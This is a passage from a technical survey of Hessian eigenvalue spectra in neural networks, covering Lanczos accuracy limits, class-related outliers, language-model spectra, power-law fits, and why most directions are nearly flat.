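Outliers that are well separated from the bulk take few steps to find. *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) found eight clear outliers in ResNet-50's Hessian with ten steps, because the largest was about 62,000 times the typical bulk eigenvalue. The tenth estimate was −1.1, which the paper attributes to noise from using only 128 images. Even the largest eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs.

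Resolving small eigenvalues takes many more Lanczos steps. As a rule of thumb, Meterez and colleagues say that m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest one divided by m². They found the results less precise for H than for G, and suggest this is because Lanczos has to resolve the extremes on both sides of zero first, which effectively halves the number of steps. The limit for H is then nearer to the largest eigenvalue divided by (m/2)².

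Both versions depend on the eigenvalues falling off quickly. If the eigenvalues were spread evenly over a range on both sides of zero, the estimates would cluster towards the ends of that range, and the gaps between estimates near zero would be roughly the largest eigenvalue divided by m.

| Measurement | Parameters | Steps | Reorthogonalized | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, relative to the largest (1/m²) |
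|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Tens of millions | 90 | Yes | 1/8,100 |
| Podorozhny | Up to 91 million | 96 | Yes | 1/9,216 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | Yes | 1/1,440,000 |
| Granziol | 70 billion | 10 | No | 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | No | 1/100 |

In the ten-step run on the 70-billion-parameter model with Wikipedia text, nine of the ten eigenvalue estimates have magnitudes in the thousands or tens of thousands, and their combined weight corresponds to about 50 eigenvalues. The tenth estimate, 0.0145, represents the other 70 billion. The run therefore gives some information about the extreme eigenvalues but almost none about how many of the rest are negative or how they are spread around zero.

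More steps at this scale would take a lot of time and storage. Each product took Granziol three hours on eight GPUs, so 1,200 would take 150 days, and storing the vectors in float32 would require 336 terabytes. Even for the much smaller model of Meterez and colleagues, 1,200 products over 10 million tokens take about as much computation as gradients over 24 billion tokens, if each product takes as much as two gradients, whereas training the model used 3 billion tokens.

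Meterez and colleagues also calculate error bands. For any value λ, they add one row and column to T, chosen so that λ is an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. The total weight of the estimates above λ is then a lower bound on the fraction of the spectrum above λ, and adding the weight at λ gives an upper bound. In the two-step example, choosing λ = 0 puts the negative fraction between 7% and 62%. Because the matrix in that example is 3 by 3, these bounds allow exactly one negative eigenvalue, which is correct. For a large matrix, a band this wide would not determine the number of negative eigenvalues.

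These bands cover only the error from stopping after m steps, not the effects of the random starting vector, the choice of data or errors in the matrix-vector products. Meterez and colleagues estimated the effect of the starting vector separately. They also tested the whole procedure on matrices with known spectra, and the estimates remained accurate far into the tail.

### Step-size failures

Granziol and Juarev tested several finite-difference step sizes ε on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Clear outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no outliers. The working range is lower than the 10⁻³ to 10⁻² that their theory suggests for float32, so testing several step sizes is safer than relying on the formula.

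The formula also omits the rounding of the parameters themselves. Since v has length one, a step of ε changes a typical parameter by only ε/√P, which is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the Pythia model at ε = 10⁻⁵. Float32 values near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a parameter of that size would usually round back to its original value. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the change is ten times larger and rounding mostly preserves it, which fits the results.

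This is a problem for the 120-billion-parameter run, which used ε = 10⁻⁴. Its typical change per parameter is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, smaller than in the Pythia run that failed. Matching the change in the Pythia run that worked at ε = 10⁻⁴ would take a step about 27 times longer. If the gradients were computed in bfloat16, the step should in theory be about a thousand times longer. Granziol and Juarev argue that ten iterations are too few for low precision to distort the result visibly, but their error analysis assumes that errors are independent across iterations and average out, which does not hold when parameters fail to move. The very large negative eigenvalues in this spectrum may be real, but confirming them would require repeating the run with larger steps.

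### Checklist for a published spectrum

- Find the number of Lanczos steps, m. For a Hessian with eigenvalues of both signs, be sceptical of any detail smaller than the largest eigenvalue divided by (m/2)². Podorozhny counts an eigenvalue as negative only if it is below −0.001 times the largest. By this rule 96 steps can support that threshold, but ten cannot.
- Check for reorthogonalization. Without it, treat close pairs of extreme eigenvalues as possible duplicates, especially after 20 or more steps.
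- Multiply each weight by P to get the number of eigenvalues it represents. A result far below one suggests an artefact. If a single estimate near zero has almost all the weight, the run cannot give the fraction of negative eigenvalues.
- For finite differences, look for a range of ε over which the spectrum stays the same, and compare ε/√P with the spacing of the numbers that store the parameters.
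- Make sure every product uses the same examples and that random features such as dropout are off or fixed. In a finite difference, any random change between the two gradients is divided by 2ε.
- On a smoothed plot, ignore the sign of anything closer to zero than the smoothing width.
- Look for repeated random starts if the claim concerns a small number of eigenvalues, and for error bands if it concerns a fraction of the spectrum.
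- Give more credence to code that has reproduced a known spectrum at the same number of steps and in the same numerical precision.

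## Reading the large eigenvalues and the tail

The positive part of a spectrum can be read from a log-log plot of the eigenvalues against their rank k, sorted from largest to smallest. Outliers appear as a group at the left followed by a sudden drop. A straight stretch further right with slope −s is a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue falls off as k to the power −s. Researchers have traced the outliers of image classifiers to the classes in the data. In the language model with the most detailed published spectrum, the largest few thousand eigenvalues belong mostly to the output layer, while the tail involves every layer.

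### Counting the outliers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, 2016) trained tiny networks to separate two clouds of points in a plane and computed every Hessian eigenvalue. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest in networks of 18 to 434 parameters, and extra parameters only added eigenvalues at or near zero. The pattern was the same with squared error and cross-entropy. When the clouds overlapped more, so that no network could separate them perfectly, the top two eigenvalues grew by more than they had varied across 5,000 random initializations. The length of the weight vector stayed about the same, so larger weights could not fully explain the growth. They concluded that the outliers depend on the data and that the bulk depends on the size of the network.

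Sagun and colleagues then varied the number of classes. Their inputs had 100 dimensions and came from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 random clusters, one per class. They counted outliers with three rules: cut at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, cut at the largest ratio, or look for the "elbow" where the plotted curve bends. These are the counts for ReLU networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on inputs of the smaller of two scales:

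| Classes | Largest gap | Largest ratio | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

Across their 15 ReLU runs, the elbow count came within one of the number of classes 13 times, the gap count 11 times and the ratio count 7 times. With tanh units, the largest gap gave 2, 2, 2 and 3 outliers for 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes, and they reported no elbow count. The number of outliers therefore does match the number of classes, but only loosely, and the elbow rule, which matches best, also leaves the most to judgement. A claim that a network has C outliers for C classes is more convincing if the cutoff rule does not depend on knowing C.

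The size of the outliers varies more easily than their number. Training on 1,000 handwritten digits with batches of 512 instead of 10 produced larger outliers, but the same number of them.

An outlier can also disappear into the bulk when there are few examples per parameter. Sagun and colleagues review a theorem by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) that covers the simplest case. Suppose G is an average of N outer products ggᵀ, where each g is a random vector with P entries. With unlimited data, G would have its true eigenvalues, one equal to ℓ and the rest equal to 1. If P/N = 4, sampling noise spreads the bulk up to 9. An ℓ of 5 then appears at 10, just outside the bulk, but an ℓ below 3 is lost inside it. This threshold does not apply directly to a trained network, where most of the true eigenvalues are close to zero instead of 1 and the entries of g are not independent. Still, an outlier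 may be missing only because the sample is small.

### Why C classes give about C outliers

Vardan Papyan confirmed the pattern in networks with tens of millions of parameters in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018). The residual term R had no outliers, so those of the Hessian must come from G. R instead accounted for most of the bulk. (Papyan writes H for the residual term and Hess for the Hessian, which is easy to misread.)

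Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, explained where the outliers of G come from. For one example with logits f and predicted probabilities p, the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ is a sum of C outer products, Σₐ pₐ(eₐ − p)(eₐ − p)ᵀ, where eₐ has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this into G = JᵀAJ turns G into the average over examples of Σₐ δₐδₐᵀ, with

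δₐ = √pₐ (∇fₐ − Σ_b p_b∇f_b).

Each example thus contributes C vectors, one per logit. Apart from its sign and the factor √pₐ, δₐ is the gradient that the loss would have if the correct label were a. Only the vector for the true class is proportional to the actual loss gradient, so averaging ordinary gradients by class is not enough to reconstruct G. The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. Group the vectors by the example's true class c and the logit a, which makes C² groups. Within a group, the average of δδᵀ equals the outer product of the group's mean with itself plus the covariance around that mean, just as the average square of a set of numbers equals the squared mean plus the variance.
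2. For a well-fitted example, p_c is close to 1, so the weighted average Σ_b p_b∇f_b is close to ∇f_c. The vector for the true class is then close to zero. The other C − 1 vectors all contain −∇f_c, so they tend to point in similar directions.
3. Average those C − 1 group means to get a single vector m_c for each class. G contains the term (C − 1) times the average of m_c m_cᵀ over the classes. This term is a sum of C outer products, so it has at most C nonzero eigenvalues.
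4. If the vectors m_c are long and distinct, and the scatter around them is small, these C eigenvalues stand out from the rest.

As a simplified example, suppose the last layer separates ten equally common classes. All examples of a class enter the layer as the same feature vector, and the ten feature vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Each prediction gives 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each wrong one. The layer's block of G then has 10 eigenvalues of 0.0091 and 80 of 0.001, and the rest are zero. The ten large eigenvalues, one for each class, are the curvatures along directions that raise the correct logit relative to all the wrong ones together. The 80 smaller ones are the curvatures along directions that raise one wrong logit and lower another.

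If the network instead gives each wrong class a probability of 0.02, the ten large eigenvalues rise to 0.0164. This fits the outlier growth that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun saw when they made their two clouds harder to separate. As the predictions approach certainty, all 90 eigenvalues shrink towards zero.

Papyan tested the explanation on three image networks, three ten-class datasets and 20 training-set sizes. The eigenvalues computed from the class vectors alone came close to the top ten of G but never exceeded them, because the rest of G only adds curvature. Any classifier can be tested this way with little compute, since the eigenvalues of the C by C matrix of dot products between the vectors m_c, suitably scaled, predict the outliers without a Lanczos run.

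Clustering by class develops during training. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the group means at first clustered by logit, whatever the true class. They switched to clustering by true class after about 18 passes through the data for ResNet-50 and about 10 for VGG16. Early in training the probabilities are nearly equal, so the average subtracted in the formula for δₐ is much the same for every class and the vector depends mainly on a, which may explain the early clustering by logit. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent Properties of the Local Geometry of Neural Loss Landscapes*, also obtained about C outliers from a simple model in which the gradients of each logit cluster together.

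Papyan's later paper, *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), describes a finer pattern, with one eigenvalue far to the right, then C − 1 less isolated ones, then a "mini-bulk" of about C² more, all above the main bulk. The mini-bulk may look like separate spikes or a continuous hump. A ten-class network can therefore appear to have 1, 10 or about 100 outliers, depending on the cutoff. The 80 smaller eigenvalues in the last-layer example are a simple version of the mini-bulk.

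Ghorbani and colleagues extended the measurements to ImageNet and reported an exception. Large isolated eigenvalues appeared quickly during training in networks without batch normalization (layers that standardize activations using the mean and variance of each batch), but were almost absent in networks with it. Papyan, however, found class outliers in networks that do use batch normalization, including VGG networks in which it replaced the dropout layers. Both findings can hold if batch normalization shrinks the outliers without removing the class structure. In that case, a small or missing gap in such a network is poor evidence that the structure is absent.

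### Class balance and depth

Two recent analyses of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, explain the large eigenvalues in other ways. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, connect the sharpness to the largest class. They use squared error and assume whitened inputs, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance v. They also assume balanced layers, whose weight matrices share the same nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions). If a network with L layers fits the labels exactly and the largest class makes up a share α of the data, its sharpness is

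L · v^(1/L) · α^(1−1/L).

For two layers and v = 1, the sharpness is 2√α. This is 0.63 for ten equal classes and 1.41 when one class makes up half the examples.

The link between sharpness and class shares still held when Singh and colleagues used a standard random initialization, which does not balance the layers, and it roughly held with tanh units. With raw instead of whitened inputs, sharpness no longer varied consistently with the largest class share. Real inputs are rarely whitened, so the class share alone is a poor predictor of sharpness in practice. The result also does not apply directly to cross-entropy, where A shrinks as the predictions become confident.

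Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, show that a gap can appear even when the data are balanced. Their networks learn a linear map that passes r directions of the whitened input through at equal strength and ignores the others. After training, the nonzero eigenvalues form two groups, and those in the upper group are L times as large as those in the lower one, where L is the number of layers. With 10 inputs, 16 outputs, r = 4 and three layers, theory predicts 16 eigenvalues in the upper group and 72 in the lower one, with a ratio of 3, and the simulation matched these predictions. The ratio also stayed close to L in tanh networks with two to seven layers.

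The factor of L appears because, when the network uses both an input direction and an output direction, any layer can change how strongly the two are connected, so the curvature from all L layers adds up. If the network uses only one of the two directions, only the first or the last layer can connect them.

These two accounts do not conflict, because both follow from the same formula. Singh and colleagues show that in balanced networks with whitened inputs, each nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to a pair of singular values σᵢ and σⱼ of the weight matrices. Leaving out the factor v, it equals

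(σᵢ^(2L) − σⱼ^(2L)) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²),

which becomes Lσ^(2L−2) when the two are equal. In the networks of Deng and colleagues, r singular values equal some number μ and the rest are zero. A pair with both values equal to μ gives Lμ^(2L−2), and a pair with one zero gives μ^(2L−2), so the ratio is L. Unequal class shares make the singular values differ from one another, which spreads the eigenvalues out further.

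The title *Depth, Not Data* overstates the result. Depth sets the ratio between the two groups, but the data determine how many eigenvalues are in each group, through r. If r equals both the number of inputs and the number of outputs, the lower group is empty and there is no gap. The upper group has r² eigenvalues, so the result does not explain why a classifier has about C outliers. Singh and colleagues prove that the sharpness lies between a lower bound and L times that bound. It is at the upper bound for whitened data but near the lower bound, which lacks the factor of L, for the original image datasets. Depth therefore probably contributes less to the gap in networks trained on real images than it does in these simulations.

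### The head and tail of a language model's spectrum

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the class argument predicts roughly one outlier per vocabulary token. Meterez and colleagues provide the best data for checking this. Their 150-million-parameter model is a 12-layer transformer with a width of 1,024, trained on 3 billion tokens of web text. A standard vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have put 40% of the parameters in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding layer, which turns the final vectors into logits. They built a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens to reduce that share to 10%, which is similar to the share in many larger models.

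They trained the model with Adam at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. They measured G and H, both raw and preconditioned, at 10%, 50% and 100% of training.

At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum has a distinct head that ends at about rank 8,192, the vocabulary size. Meterez and colleagues measured each layer type's share of an eigenvector by summing the eigenvector's squared entries within that type. These shares add up to 1 because the eigenvector has unit length. In the head, most of the total falls in the unembedding layer. They connect this to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to give all examples of a class nearly the same final features.

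This agrees with the class argument, though they did not compute class means to test it directly. The language model cannot match the simplified last layer exactly, because 8,192 feature vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens are also far more common than others, so a group of equal outliers would be surprising. It is more realistic to look for a head of the spectrum that slopes down and then changes slope near the vocabulary size.

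At a batch size of 1,024, the concentration in the unembedding layer disappears. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam, arguing that the unembedding layer's curvature lies along individual coordinates. Large-batch Adam could then cancel it completely by rescaling each coordinate, while small-batch Adam would cancel only its square root. The preconditioned Hessian at this batch size has other extreme outliers, both positive and negative, all in the first weight matrix of the MLP blocks (the layers between attention layers). The suggested cause is neurons that almost never activate. Their gradients are close to zero, so Adam's running average ν shrinks toward zero, and dividing by its square root magnifies whatever curvature remains. If this is right, these outliers result from this division and have nothing to do with classes. It is therefore worth checking which layer the outliers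 in a preconditioned spectrum lie in before interpreting them.

Beyond the head, the eigenvectors spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each. The exponents of 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H describe this part of the spectrum. Between ranks 100,000 and 10 million, the eigenvalues of G would therefore fall by a factor of about 83 and those of H by a factor of about 20.

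To compare the tails, Meterez and colleagues shifted the curves so they met at rank one million. The curves for all three batch sizes, with and without preconditioning, then overlapped, most clearly for G between ranks 100,000 and 10 million. The height of the tail varies between runs, so only its slope is the same. The spectra also changed little between the middle and the end of training. These results come from one architecture at one size, so they do not show whether the exponents hold for larger models.

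The smaller exponent for H means H has relatively more curvature far down the spectrum than G. The extra curvature must come from R, since H = G + R. This matches Papyan's finding in image networks that R accounts for most of the bulk.

### Comparing power-law exponents

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, also found power laws in the Hessian spectra of convolutional networks and language models. They proposed an explanation based on maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the least specific distribution that satisfies given constraints. They found that a language model's power law can be used to predict how well the model generalizes during training, while sharpness measures were nearly useless for this.

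Two exponents are comparable only if the fits cover the same part of the spectrum. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues trained, the top 1,000 eigenvalues are all in the head, while the exponents of 0.96 and 0.65 describe eigenvalues far beyond it. In a ten-class image network, the top 1,000 would include the class outliers, the mini-bulk and part of the main bulk.

Even a smooth spectrum can give different exponents at its two ends. Take a made-up spectrum in which the k-th eigenvalue is k⁻¹ + 0.01k^(−½). The first term dominates at the top and the second in the tail, and they are equal at rank 10,000. The local exponent is minus the slope of the log-log plot at a given rank:

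| Rank k | Local exponent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55 |

A fit to the top 1,000 eigenvalues gives an exponent between 0.9 and 1, and a fit from rank 100,000 to 10 million gives one between 0.5 and 0.6. Both fits would look good on a plot, but neither could be used to predict the other end of the spectrum. A real network's spectrum may well be a mixture of this kind, because G and R contribute differently at different ranks.

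The fitting method also affects the result. If every eigenvalue has equal weight, a fit to ranks 1 to 1,000 depends mostly on the 900 eigenvalues beyond rank 100. Spacing the points evenly on the logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same influence.

Some papers quote an exponent for the density of eigenvalues rather than for their decay with rank. If the density falls off as λ to the power −β, the number of eigenvalues above λ falls off as λ to the power −(β − 1), so s = 1/(β − 1). The values s = 0.96 and s = 0.65 correspond to β of about 2.04 and 2.54. A steeper density therefore means a flatter plot against rank.

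## Why most directions are nearly flat

Most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian lie near zero because the network has far more parameters than independent ways of changing its outputs. A small dataset limits how many independent changes can affect the loss, a change in one layer can cancel a change in another, and some inputs hardly vary. Under ideal conditions these causes produce eigenvalues of exactly zero, and otherwise they produce small ones. Random matrix models instead treat the Hessian as a draw from a statistical distribution. They reproduce many features of real spectra, but they reproduce the concentration near zero only if the modeller builds it in.

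### Telling an exact zero from a small eigenvalue

Double-precision arithmetic (float64) keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding turns an eigenvalue of exactly zero into roughly 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) computed full Hessians of small networks in float64 for this reason. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature cannot resolve eigenvalues anywhere near that small.

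Even in a large model, we can test the Hessian computation directly by computing one Hessian-vector product along a direction that should be exactly flat. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so adding the same vector to every row of the output layer's weight matrix does not change the loss. Arjevani points out that this gives at least one exact zero eigenvalue for each unit that feeds the output layer, whether or not the network is at a critical point. If the product for such a direction isn't zero to within rounding, the code is wrong or the numerical precision is too low.

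ReLU networks can have the opposite problem, where the computed curvature is zero but the true curvature is positive. One example is the output max(0, x − w), averaged over inputs x from a standard normal distribution. For any single input, the second derivative in w is zero except at the kink, x = w, so automatic differentiation returns zero however many inputs it averages over. But moving w changes which inputs lie above the kink, and the second derivative of the true average is the normal density at w, about 0.40 at w = 0. Arjevani concludes that the Hessians that researchers usually compute for ReLU networks need not converge to the Hessian of the expected loss. The missing terms belong to R, so they vanish when the network fits its targets exactly.

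### Too few examples

With n examples and C outputs, G has rank at most nC. For softmax with cross-entropy, the bound is n(C − 1), because adding the same constant to all of an example's logits doesn't change the loss.

In a ten-class image network with 410,880 parameters, at least 401,880 of G's eigenvalues (98%) are exactly zero when G is measured on 1,000 images. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the bound on the rank is 450,000, which exceeds the number of parameters and so no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues. Language models reach this point with few tokens. About 20,500 are enough for a model with 168 million parameters and a vocabulary of 8,192.

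Arjevani finds the near-zero bulk in small networks even when the examples far outnumber the parameters, and also in the Hessian of the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. So a small sample can add zeros to G, but it cannot be the main cause of the bulk.

### What a linear network can compute

Exact formulas exist for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. Let r be the rank of the input covariance matrix, M the total number of hidden units, L the number of layers, and q the smallest of r, C and the hidden widths. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann proved that, when every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows,

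rank(G) = q(r + C − q).

The right-hand side counts the free numbers in a C by r matrix of rank q. However many layers the network has, it computes a single matrix of this kind, and G registers only changes to that matrix. For the full Hessian they proved an upper bound, and found in every experiment that the rank at initialization was exactly

rank(H) = 2qM − Lq² + q(r + C).

One of their test networks had 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, so q is 10, M is 110 and L is 5. The next table gives the ranks for this network and for wider versions of it.

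| Hidden widths | Parameters | Rank of G | Rank of H at initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 20, 20 | 5,200 | 640 (12%) | 2,440 (47%) |
| 100, 40, 40, 40 | 14,000 | 640 (4.6%) | 4,640 (33%) |
| 500, 200, 200, 200 | 214,000 | 640 (0.3%) | 22,240 (10%) |

The rank of G stays at 640, the number of entries in a 10 by 64 matrix, while the rank of H grows in proportion to the width. The difference comes from R. In a linear network with squared error, R depends on the errors only through their correlation with the inputs, which is zero at the best linear fit even if the individual errors are large. Training to the minimum therefore reduces the rank of H in the first row from 2,440 to 640.

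Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2023), in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to convolutional networks. Their upper bounds on the rank of H also assume linear units and are exact for one hidden layer. As the number of channels grows at a fixed depth, the parameter count grows quadratically but the rank at initialization grows only linearly, so the rank grows as the square root of the parameter count.

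With nonlinear units, many tiny eigenvalues replace the zeros. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann could prove only one zero eigenvalue per active hidden unit at a minimum of the loss. The formula for linear networks still locates the drop in the spectrum. In a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, keeping only the number of eigenvectors given by the formula reproduced the Hessian with a relative error of 0.002%. This error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, so its low value does not mean the small ones are negligible for a measure that counts every eigenvalue equally.

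### Continuous symmetries

The rank formulas give the number of zero eigenvalues, and the loss's symmetries give the corresponding directions. A continuous symmetry is a family of transformations φ(α, θ) of the parameters θ, with φ(0, θ) = θ, that leaves the loss unchanged for every α and θ. Let ξ(θ) be the derivative of φ with respect to α at α = 0, which is the direction in which θ starts to move.

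1. The loss does not change along the motion, so ∇L(θ)·ξ(θ) = 0.
2. This holds at every θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is also zero. The product rule gives Hξ + Dᵀ∇L = 0, where D is the matrix of first derivatives of ξ.
3. At a critical point ∇L = 0, which leaves Hξ = 0. The symmetry direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

In the model f = uv with target 1, multiplying u and dividing v by the same number gives the direction ξ = (u, −v). At u = v = 1.1 the gradient is (0.231, 0.231), so Dᵀ∇L is (0.231, −0.231) and Hξ = −Dᵀ∇L is (−0.231, 0.231). This is −0.21 times ξ, so the nonzero gradient accounts for all of the negative eigenvalue found earlier at this point.

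In two cases, a symmetry produces exact zeros even away from critical points. For the shift of the logits, ξ is the same everywhere, so D is zero and Hξ = 0 at every θ. If a symmetry leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as rescaling does, then Jξ = 0, so Gξ = 0 at every θ. Exact zeros are thus easier to count in G than in H. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the outputs unchanged, but no continuous path of symmetries connects the two arrangements, so the swap produces no zero eigenvalue.

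### ReLU networks as nearly linear networks

Linear networks have many more continuous symmetries than ReLU networks. In a two-layer linear network W₂W₁x with m inputs, m hidden units and C outputs, replacing W₁ with BW₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible m by m matrix B. B has m² entries, so there are m² symmetry directions. Kühn and Rosenow constructed these directions and showed that they span all the zero eigenvalues at a minimum, leaving mC nonzero ones. With m = 20 and C = 3, 400 of the 460 eigenvalues are zero. ReLU units allow only rescaling, where B is diagonal with positive entries, so symmetry guarantees only 20 of those 400 zeros.

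Kühn and Rosenow propose that the other directions make up the near-zero bulk. They tested this with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 1 − ε, so that ε = 0 gives a linear network and ε = 1 an ordinary ReLU network. They evaluated the Hessian where the network perfectly matched its target, a "teacher" network with the same architecture. Almost all the eigenvalues that were zero in the linear network grew as ε², up to ε = 1. At a perfect fit with squared error, H is the average of JᵀJ. Along a former symmetry direction, the outputs change only in proportion to ε, so the curvature, which is the average square of that change, grows as ε².

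At ε = 1, ε² is no longer small, so the ε² law alone does not explain why the eigenvalues are small there. For Gaussian inputs, the Hessian of the ReLU network is exactly a quarter of the linear network's Hessian plus a quarter of the Hessian of a network that uses the absolute value |z| as its nonlinearity. Replacing z by |z| changes only the signs of the first derivatives, so the eigenvalues of these two Hessians have the same sum. That sum is concentrated in 60 directions for the linear part but spread over many more for the absolute-value part, so individual bulk eigenvalues are small, though together they can account for a sizeable share of the curvature.

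The eigenvectors support the proposal. Kühn and Rosenow projected each eigenvector of the ReLU Hessian onto the symmetry directions of the linear network and computed the squared length of the projection. For a random vector this would be 0.87, because the symmetry directions span most of the space. It was close to 1 for the bulk eigenvectors and close to 0 for the leading ones, except for three outliers that come from the average gradient.

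Kühn and Rosenow then trained a three-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, ten outputs and 410,880 parameters. Its test accuracy was 53%. Before training, they rescaled the 100 input directions of highest variance to equal variance and left the others with much smaller variance. A linear network with 100 effective inputs and nine effective outputs has 100 × 9 = 900 high-curvature directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading Hessian eigenvectors of the trained network had almost no overlap with the linear network's flat directions, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. Beyond the 900th eigenvector, the overlap rose to nearly 1. They could compute only 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of the 900 predicted directions, so the remaining 400,000 or so must lie almost entirely among the flat ones.

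The figure of 900 depends on how the inputs were prepared. Symmetry alone leaves 3,072 × 9 = 27,648 directions with curvature. The further reduction to 900 comes from low-variance inputs, because curvature along a first-layer weight scales with the square of the input it multiplies. If a pixel is always black, the curvature is exactly zero along the weights that multiply it. The change at the 900th eigenvector was gradual when the inputs kept their original variances.

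The exact symmetries of this network, 256 rescalings and 128 logit shifts, guarantee only 384 zero eigenvalues in G, less than 0.1% of the total. Nearly all of the directions in the bulk are therefore only approximately flat.

Kühn and Rosenow expect the same mechanism in the fully connected blocks of transformers, but they did not measure it there. Attention adds exact symmetries because, in a plain attention head, the query and key weights affect the output only through their product. A head of dimension 64 in a model of width 1,024 therefore has 64² = 4,096 exact symmetry directions among its 131,072 query and key weights, about 3%.

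### Symmetries of the Hessian alone

Some flat directions and repeated eigenvalues don't correspond to any symmetry of the weights. Arjevani instead looks for matrices g that satisfy gᵀHg = H. If g is a rotation or reflection, then Hg = gH, so g maps each eigenvector v to an eigenvector gv with the same eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is repeated unless gv is a multiple of v.

Such a g can exist even when no symmetry of the network leaves the trained weights unchanged. Arjevani's simplest example is a three-layer ReLU network with two units in every layer, which separates two clouds of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Swapping the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged, and at the minimum the network's output depends only on their sum. Therefore, if we keep the trained weights fixed and swap the two columns of a small change to the first layer, the change has the same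 average effect on the loss.

Without a bias in the final layer, this network has 16 parameters, and its Hessian has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal eigenvalues. Restoring the two final biases breaks the symmetry. The Hessian then has 12 zero eigenvalues, one equal pair and four single eigenvalues, and the two largest are outliers. Arjevani proposes more generally that the clusters in real spectra come from repeated eigenvalues in a nearby, more symmetric problem.

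Two of the zeros in this example come from units that are off. For any input, only one of the two first-layer units is active. The weight from each first-layer unit to the opposite second-layer unit is negative, so it only holds that unit at zero, and making it more or less negative changes nothing.

Arjevani's second test problem is a regression in which a network with ten inputs, ten units in each hidden layer and one output learns the sum of max(0, xᵢ). The network has 231 parameters. At the minima that Arjevani analyses, 120 eigenvalues are exactly zero even with unlimited data, and rescaling symmetries explain only 20 of them. The second-layer units are always on at these minima, so the last two layers act as a linear network. The loss therefore depends only on 100 first-layer weights, ten first-layer biases, ten numbers for the combined last layers and one constant. Subtracting ten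 rescalings from these 121 quantities leaves 111 nonzero eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow found an approximate form of this linear redundancy, which is exact here. The number of outliers in this problem grows with the number of inputs although there is only one output, so the class structure that produces outliers in classifiers cannot be their only source.

For 15 Gaussian clusters with random centres, Arjevani uses a set of perpendicular centres close to the real ones as the symmetric reference. One repeated eigenvalue of the reference splits into 14 outliers, one fewer than the number of classes. There is less evidence from real data. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the expected bands appear in the last two layers only when distances between parameters are measured differently. In ordinary coordinates, the bands spread into looser clusters. The account is most precise where the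 minimum is known exactly, and it becomes harder to check as the data become less symmetric.

### Random matrix models

In *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, Liao and Mahoney (2021) derived the exact limiting spectrum for models that pass a single weighted sum wᵀx through a loss function, with Gaussian inputs and large numbers of examples and parameters. The Hessian of such a model is the average of ℓ″xxᵀ over the examples, where ℓ″ is the second derivative of each example's loss. Its spectrum can have one bulk or several, with or without a finite edge, depending on the loss and the input variances. Isolated eigenvalues can come from the average input or, even when that average is zero, from the model itself.

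The Marčenko-Pastur law, the best-known eigenvalue distribution in random matrix theory, describes the Hessian only in special cases, such as squared error with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In one simulation, doubling the variance of half the inputs left a single bulk of eigenvalues, and quadrupling it produced two.

These models have one layer, so they lack the redundancy between layers that makes deep networks flat. With squared error, 800 parameters, 6,000 examples and uncorrelated inputs of variance one, the Marčenko-Pastur law puts the entire bulk of the spectrum between 0.40 and 1.86, with no eigenvalue near zero.

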